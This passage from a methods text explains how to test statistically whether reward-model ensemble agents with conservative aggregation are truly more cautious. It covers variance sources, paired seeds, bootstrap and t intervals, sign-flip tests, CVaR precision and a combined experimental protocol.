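Lowering k changes which labels the agent chooses as well as how often it asks for help, whereas a standard risk–coverage curve keeps one classifier and varies only its threshold for declining to answer. Raising the reward for help is closer to varying only that threshold. With a help reward of 0.5, the averaging control had 99.48% coverage and 0.38% wrong answers. The 5-of-10 agent with a help reward of 0.25 had nearly the same coverage, 99.59%, but 0.52% wrong answers. On familiar digits, then, raising the reward for help may reduce wrong answers more than mild conservatism does at similar coverage. The comparison needs repeating, since the published table for a help reward of 0.5 has an impossible entry for another policy.

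Measuring selective risk requires knowing which answers are wrong, but pictures of clothing have no correct digit label. The 1-of-20 agent answers 54% of the even mixture, and 10% of those answers are wrong if every digit label on clothing counts as an error. By the same rule, an averaging control that asked about random pictures at the same rate would get 50% of its answers wrong. The size of the agent's advantage depends on counting all such labels as errors.

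### What a repeat has to repeat

Researchers use the word "run" for anything from reshuffling a list of reward models to starting the whole experiment again. Five parts of a caution experiment can vary by chance:

| Source of randomness | What a full repeat changes | In the ten runs of the image study |
|---|---|---|
| Reward data | The examples or preference labels | Same each time |
| Reward-model training | Starting weights and order of examples | Same 2,000 networks |
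| Reward sampling | Which reward functions each round draws | Reshuffled |
| Policy training | The learner's own random choices | None, as the update rule is deterministic |
| Environment | Starting positions, obstacles or test pictures | Same pictures |

Only one source varied between the ten runs. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a formula that shows how little more runs of this kind can add. If v is the variance of a single run's result, and ρ is the average correlation between runs that share a component, then the average of k runs has this variance:

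v/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × v

With ρ = 0.5, using ten runs reduces the variance to 0.55v, and using a hundred reduces it to 0.505v. More runs cannot reduce it below 0.5v, because the shared component contributes the same error to every run.

The shared data may also matter most. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, in five ordinary prediction tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and new starting weights generally caused less than half as much. However many times they repeated an experiment with only new starting weights, the repeats were equivalent to at most about two fully independent ones. None of the five tasks involved reward ensembles, but the results give no reason to treat new weights as a substitute for new data.

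A full repeat of the image study would be feasible. Mohammedalamen and colleagues report about 50 hours of graphics-processor time per experiment, so ten new ensembles would take about 500 hours. They could also have computed a separate 1-of-10 policy from each half of their existing ensemble, with no further training. The two policies would then have come from separately trained reward models, though with the same data.

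Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, makes a result reproducible but doesn't make it reliable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) object that results from a fixed seed don't show how an algorithm would perform with other seeds, and that the seed may favour one algorithm over another.

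The choice of test pictures is a separate source of uncertainty. The 1-of-20 agent's help rate on digits was 2.83%, with a published spread across runs of 0.01 percentage points. But a different set of 10,000 digits would give a somewhat different rate, with a standard error of √(0.0283 × 0.9717 / 10,000), or 0.17 percentage points. Testing on more pictures would reduce that error but would not remove the need for more ensembles. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, similarly notes that 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

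### Paired comparisons

A conservative agent and its averaging control should use the same ensemble in each repeat. If the ensemble happens to be unusually divided, both agents will tend to ask more often, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of that shared variation. If the two agents' results have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ and correlation ρ, the average difference over n pairs has this variance:

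(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows how much pairing runs by seed can matter. Sharma trained a simulated government's tax policy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma analysed the runs in pairs. It widened to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when Sharma treated the two groups as independent.

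Pairing can make a comparison less precise when the correlation is negative, which is a real possibility for conservative policies because they are meant to do well where others do badly. Suppose Bold, from the earlier example, returns 10 under seven reward functions and −8 under three, while another policy returns 2 under the same seven and 4 under the other three. The difference between their returns on the same reward function has a standard deviation of 9.2, compared with 8.3 if the functions were drawn independently for each policy. Scoring both on the same functions is still better for learning how the policies differ under each reward function, but a precise answer will require more functions.

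Two agents that share a seed can still get different environments. Patterson and colleagues describe a program that uses one stream of random numbers for both the agent and the environment. Initializing a larger network uses more of these numbers, so that agent's environment starts in a different state. They recommend separate streams for the agent and the environment. In the driving task, the cars might still meet different obstacles even with separate streams, since a fast car reaches new road sooner than a slow one. The experimenter could assign obstacles to stretches of road in advance so that both cars meet the same ones.

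### Intervals from a few repeats

Suppose an experimenter trains five new ensembles and computes the effect from the matched-rate formula for each. The results are 48, 55, 62, 65 and 70 points, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation s of 8.6. The usual interval for an average is:

average ± t × s/√n

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating spread from a small sample. For 95% confidence, t is 4.30 with three repeats, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten. The five ensembles give an interval from 49 to 71 points.

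That formula assumes that results follow something close to a bell curve. The *percentile bootstrap* does not:

1. Draw five results at random from the five, allowing repeats.
2. Compute their average.
3. Do this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling the five results gives a range of about 53 to 66 points, which is narrower than the t interval. With so few repeats, the narrower range is a warning sign, because resampling can only reuse the five observed values.

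Estimates of how many runs the bootstrap needs differ. Agarwal and colleagues found it worked well with ten runs on each of 26 Atari games. They resampled runs separately within each game and computed intervals for medians and for the *interquartile mean*, the average after discarding the highest and lowest quarter of scores. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 tasks, then checked how often intervals from small samples contained the true average. They needed between 10 and 100 runs per task, depending on how they weighted the tasks. Part of the difference is probably because plain averages include the worst runs.

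A test of caution most needs to capture bad runs, so the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest quarter of scores, is a poor main measure for it. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which about 5% of training runs ended very badly. Ten runs contain no such failure 60% of the time, and the experimenter then overestimates the average and underestimates the spread. Even when the ten runs include a failure, the interquartile mean would hide it.

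A few runs without a failure are also weak evidence that an agent rarely fails. If an agent has no failures in n independent runs, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 31% for ten runs and 7.1% for fifty. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds and gets the same 7.1% upper limit with the Wilson interval.

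Some recent studies add a *sign-flip test* for paired results. If conservative aggregation made no difference, and the paired differences were symmetric around zero, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test tries every combination of signs and calculates the share whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Five pairs have 32 combinations, and the observed signs and their exact reverse always qualify, so the test cannot give a probability below 6.25%. In the invented example, the result therefore cannot meet the conventional 5% threshold, even though all five ensembles show an effect of at least 48 points.

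With eight pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.8%. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a study of language agents that look for evidence before answering, uses eight seeds and six main comparisons. Correcting for six comparisons raises the smallest possible p-value to 4.7%, so even a perfectly consistent effect only just passes the usual 5% threshold. An experimenter who tests several values of k on several sets of novel pictures will need more ensembles.

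Failing such a test does not show that two agents behave alike. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wide interval may just reflect too little computing power. To argue that conservative aggregation adds nothing beyond averaging, an experimenter needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

Jordan and colleagues argue that ranking similar algorithms reliably often takes too much computation, and that researchers should put more effort into controlled experiments on why an algorithm works. Testing whether an agent asks more about boots than about digits is one such experiment. The effects in caution tests can be large, and detecting a gap of 86 points does not take hundreds of runs.

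### Three kinds of worst case

CVaR measures different things depending on what varies. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the final scores of separate training runs, to show how bad an unlucky run can be, and to repeated episodes with one finished policy, to show how bad its unlucky episodes are. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the episode measure for trained agents. Measuring caution towards an uncertain reward requires a third version, in which the reward function varies.

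Confusing chance with uncertainty about the reward function can make a cautious policy look reckless. For example, a policy might accept the earlier lottery, whose payoffs of 10 or −8 are the same under every sampled reward function. The experimenter should average over episodes within each reward function, then average the lowest of those results across functions. This gives a CVaR of 4.6, the same as the mean. Pooling all the episodes and averaging the worst 5% would instead give −8, which reflects only chance.

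CVaR estimates are less precise than estimates of the mean. For n independent reward functions and a worst share q, a standard large-sample approximation is:

standard error of CVaR ≈ √([variance within the worst share + (1 − q) × (value at risk − CVaR)²] / (q × n))

If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error over 2,000 held-out reward functions is 0.22 for the mean and 0.55 for the average of the worst 5%. With 100 functions, the standard errors are 1.0 and about 2.5, and the second figure is only a rough estimate because the worst 5% contains just five functions.

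These errors apply to one fixed policy and one belief. To include the variation between ensembles, the experimenter should resample whole repeats and recompute the CVaR each time, as Chan and colleagues do for their measures across runs. Resampling still cannot reveal a disaster that is missing from all the sampled reward functions.

### A combined protocol

These controls fit into one experiment:

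1. Before training, define the familiar and novel situations, what would count as careful behaviour in each, and the main measure. Choose k and N on separate ensembles, to avoid the optimiser's curse.
2. Train at least ten ensembles, each on a new sample of reward data with new starting weights. Keep some reward models in each ensemble for scoring only.
3. From each ensemble, compute the conservative policy, the averaging control and many single-estimate policies. Use the same planning method for all of them.
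4. Run every policy in familiar and novel situations, with the same environment for all the policies in a repeat.
5. Compute the gap between novel and familiar behaviour for each policy, and subtract the averaging control's gap from the conservative policy's.
6. Change the reward for the help action, then remove the action. Add a diagnostic choice in which the option with the higher average also has the worse bad cases.
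7. Score the policies on the held-out reward functions, averaging over episodes first. Report the mean and the average of a stated worst share.
8. Where a judge reward or correct answers exist, plot a risk–coverage curve.
9. Report paired differences with intervals, and publish the result of every repeat, including the worst.

Few experimenters will be able to do all of this for a large language model. The averaging control and the tests in familiar situations are the last things to cut, because they require no new reward models and rule out the two explanations that most often fit the published results.

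| Outcome | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The conservative agent asks more than the averaging control in novel situations and about as often in familiar ones | Conservative aggregation made it more cautious |
| Both agents ask more than the single-estimate policies, with a narrow interval around no difference between them | Averaging accounts for the increase |
| The conservative agent asks more in novel and familiar situations by similar amounts | It is passive |
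| Its help rate stays the same whatever help pays | It has a fixed liking for the action |
| It asks no more often than the control, but randomises between answers or picks ones that lose less when wrong | It is hedging, which a count of help actions misses |
| It asks more often, and more of its answers are wrong | Its reward models have probably not learned what help pays |
| The effect is steady when one ensemble is reshuffled but varies widely between new ensembles | The first result depended on a lucky ensemble |
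| Its worst cases improve on the reward functions used for training but not on held-out ones | The policy has fitted the particular sample |
| It passes the behavioural tests but scores badly on the judge reward | It may be cautious about a mistaken belief, or too cautious for the task |
| The interval includes both no effect and a large one | The experiment needs more repeats |
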